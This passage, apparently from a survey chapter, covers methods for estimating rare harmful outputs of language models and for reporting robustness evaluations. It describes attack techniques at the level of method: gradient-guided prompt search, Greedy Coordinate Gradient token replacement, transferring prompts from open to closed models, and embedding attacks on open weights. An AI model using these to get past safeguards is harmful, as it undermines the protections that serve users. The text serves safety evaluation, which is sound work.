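Evaluators can also estimate how likely a language model is to produce a particular bad output, without trying to guarantee that it never will. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a chosen token would be a model's top prediction on random prompts, such as strings of Python tokens. They measured the true rates, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using about 4.3 billion (2^32) runs of the model. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

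One of their approaches, *importance sampling*, draws prompts from a new distribution that makes the rare output more common and corrects for the change:

P(event) = average over draws from q of [p(x)/q(x) if the event occurs, otherwise 0]

Here p(x) is the original probability of prompt x and q(x) is its new probability. Suppose one prompt in a million triggers the output, and the new distribution makes each triggering prompt 10,000 times as likely. About 100 of 10,000 draws will then trigger it. Each of those 100 counts as 1/10,000 of a hit, so together they count as 0.01 hits in 10,000 draws, which is the correct rate of one in a million.

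Wu and Hilton used gradients to search for prompts likely to cause a failure, much as an attacker would. Their method therefore has the same weakness as an attack, because the search can miss the prompts that cause a failure. When it does, the estimated probability of failure is too low, and often zero.

Their other approach avoids this search. It records internal vectors from ordinary prompts, splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the share of these that would produce the chosen token is the estimate of its probability. Wu and Hilton illustrate the potential advantage with a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating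 the model's output as random.

Importance sampling was more accurate in their tests, and both approaches beat plain sampling. Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as zero, while recombination tended to overestimate it. Their version of splitting, which moves internal vectors instead of prompts, had less overall bias but varied more from token to token. An evaluator who worries more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm might still prefer the overestimates.

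These methods are far from ready for large models. Both studies used transformers with one to four layers and considered only one output token at a time.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied complete replies from larger models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They kept the prompt fixed and measured how often the model's randomly sampled replies were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it replied once to each, always choosing the most likely token. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests.

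Mistakes by the automated judge could inflate the second figure. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so its errors probably do not explain most of the result for Llama.

To reduce the sampling needed, Angell and colleagues sampled from a copy of the model that they had steered towards harmful replies, then used importance sampling to correct for the steering. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. Harmless rewording of a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the rate for similar prompts.

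In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used small tests to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set was to produce a bad output. They measured this probability for each test prompt, then extrapolated from the ten highest values. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it does not cover an attacker who adapts to the model.

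### What a sound report contains

Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack that most researchers accept. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, found no unified set of measures or benchmarks for them. An attack success rate, as Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, notes, measures vulnerability only to a fixed family of attacks. Readers therefore need enough detail to judge each result. For a comparison of noise and attacks, a sound report gives:

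- **The size of both changes.** The noise and the attack should have the same budget in the same norm, and the report should include the sizes measured after clipping and rounding.
- **A matched random baseline.** The control should copy the attack's location and statistical structure where these matter. Dai and colleagues' first preprint, for example, lacked random controls for pixels and embeddings. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least 10,000 noise draws per input, which would put the 3/N limit at 0.03%.
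- **The unperturbed score and the chance level.** A fall from 60% to 50% is modest on open questions, but on yes-or-no questions it removes all evidence of skill.
- **Several noise scales.** The evaluator should increase the noise until the model begins to fail, because a clean result at one level says little about where failures start.
- **The strength of the attack.** The report should show accuracy over a range of budgets, along with the number of steps and restarts. If it uses several attacks, it should count each input as broken when any of them succeeds. Two attacks that each break half the inputs could together break all of them.
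- **Who or what chooses the perturbation.** Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to state what the attacker wants, knows and can change. They advise assuming that the attacker knows how any defence works. For a camera in bad weather, the report should instead explain why the chosen noise resembles what the camera will encounter.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item. Evaluators who test generated text also need to state how many replies they sampled per prompt and how they judged them. Otherwise, readers can mistake ordinary variation between replies for an effect of the perturbation.

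### Whether pixel and embedding attacks matter when users can only type

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that attack tests that limit the size of a change poorly match real threats, since an attacker may have no reason to keep the change small. They defend these tests because the limits are precise enough to measure progress, and argue that a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

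That argument is convincing for models that accept images, because anyone who can upload a picture can also alter its pixels. It is weaker for typed text. Maloyan argues that methods from computer vision are hard to transfer to language models because tokens are discrete and models generate them one at a time. For example, the embedding changes tested on BERT-tiny were far too small to turn one token into another, so a guarantee against them does not cover any other prompt.

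Embedding tests can still help protect a text-only service. Wu and Hilton note that training against attacks on internal vectors can work even when harmful prompts are too hard to find. Gradients can also guide a search for real tokens, as in the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack, which repeatedly replaces tokens in a prompt. Attacks often transfer between models, so someone could build a prompt on an open model and type it into a closed one. But an evaluator has to search over text to estimate the risk from such prompts.

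When the developer publishes the model's weights, an embedding attack is itself a realistic threat, because anyone can run a copy.
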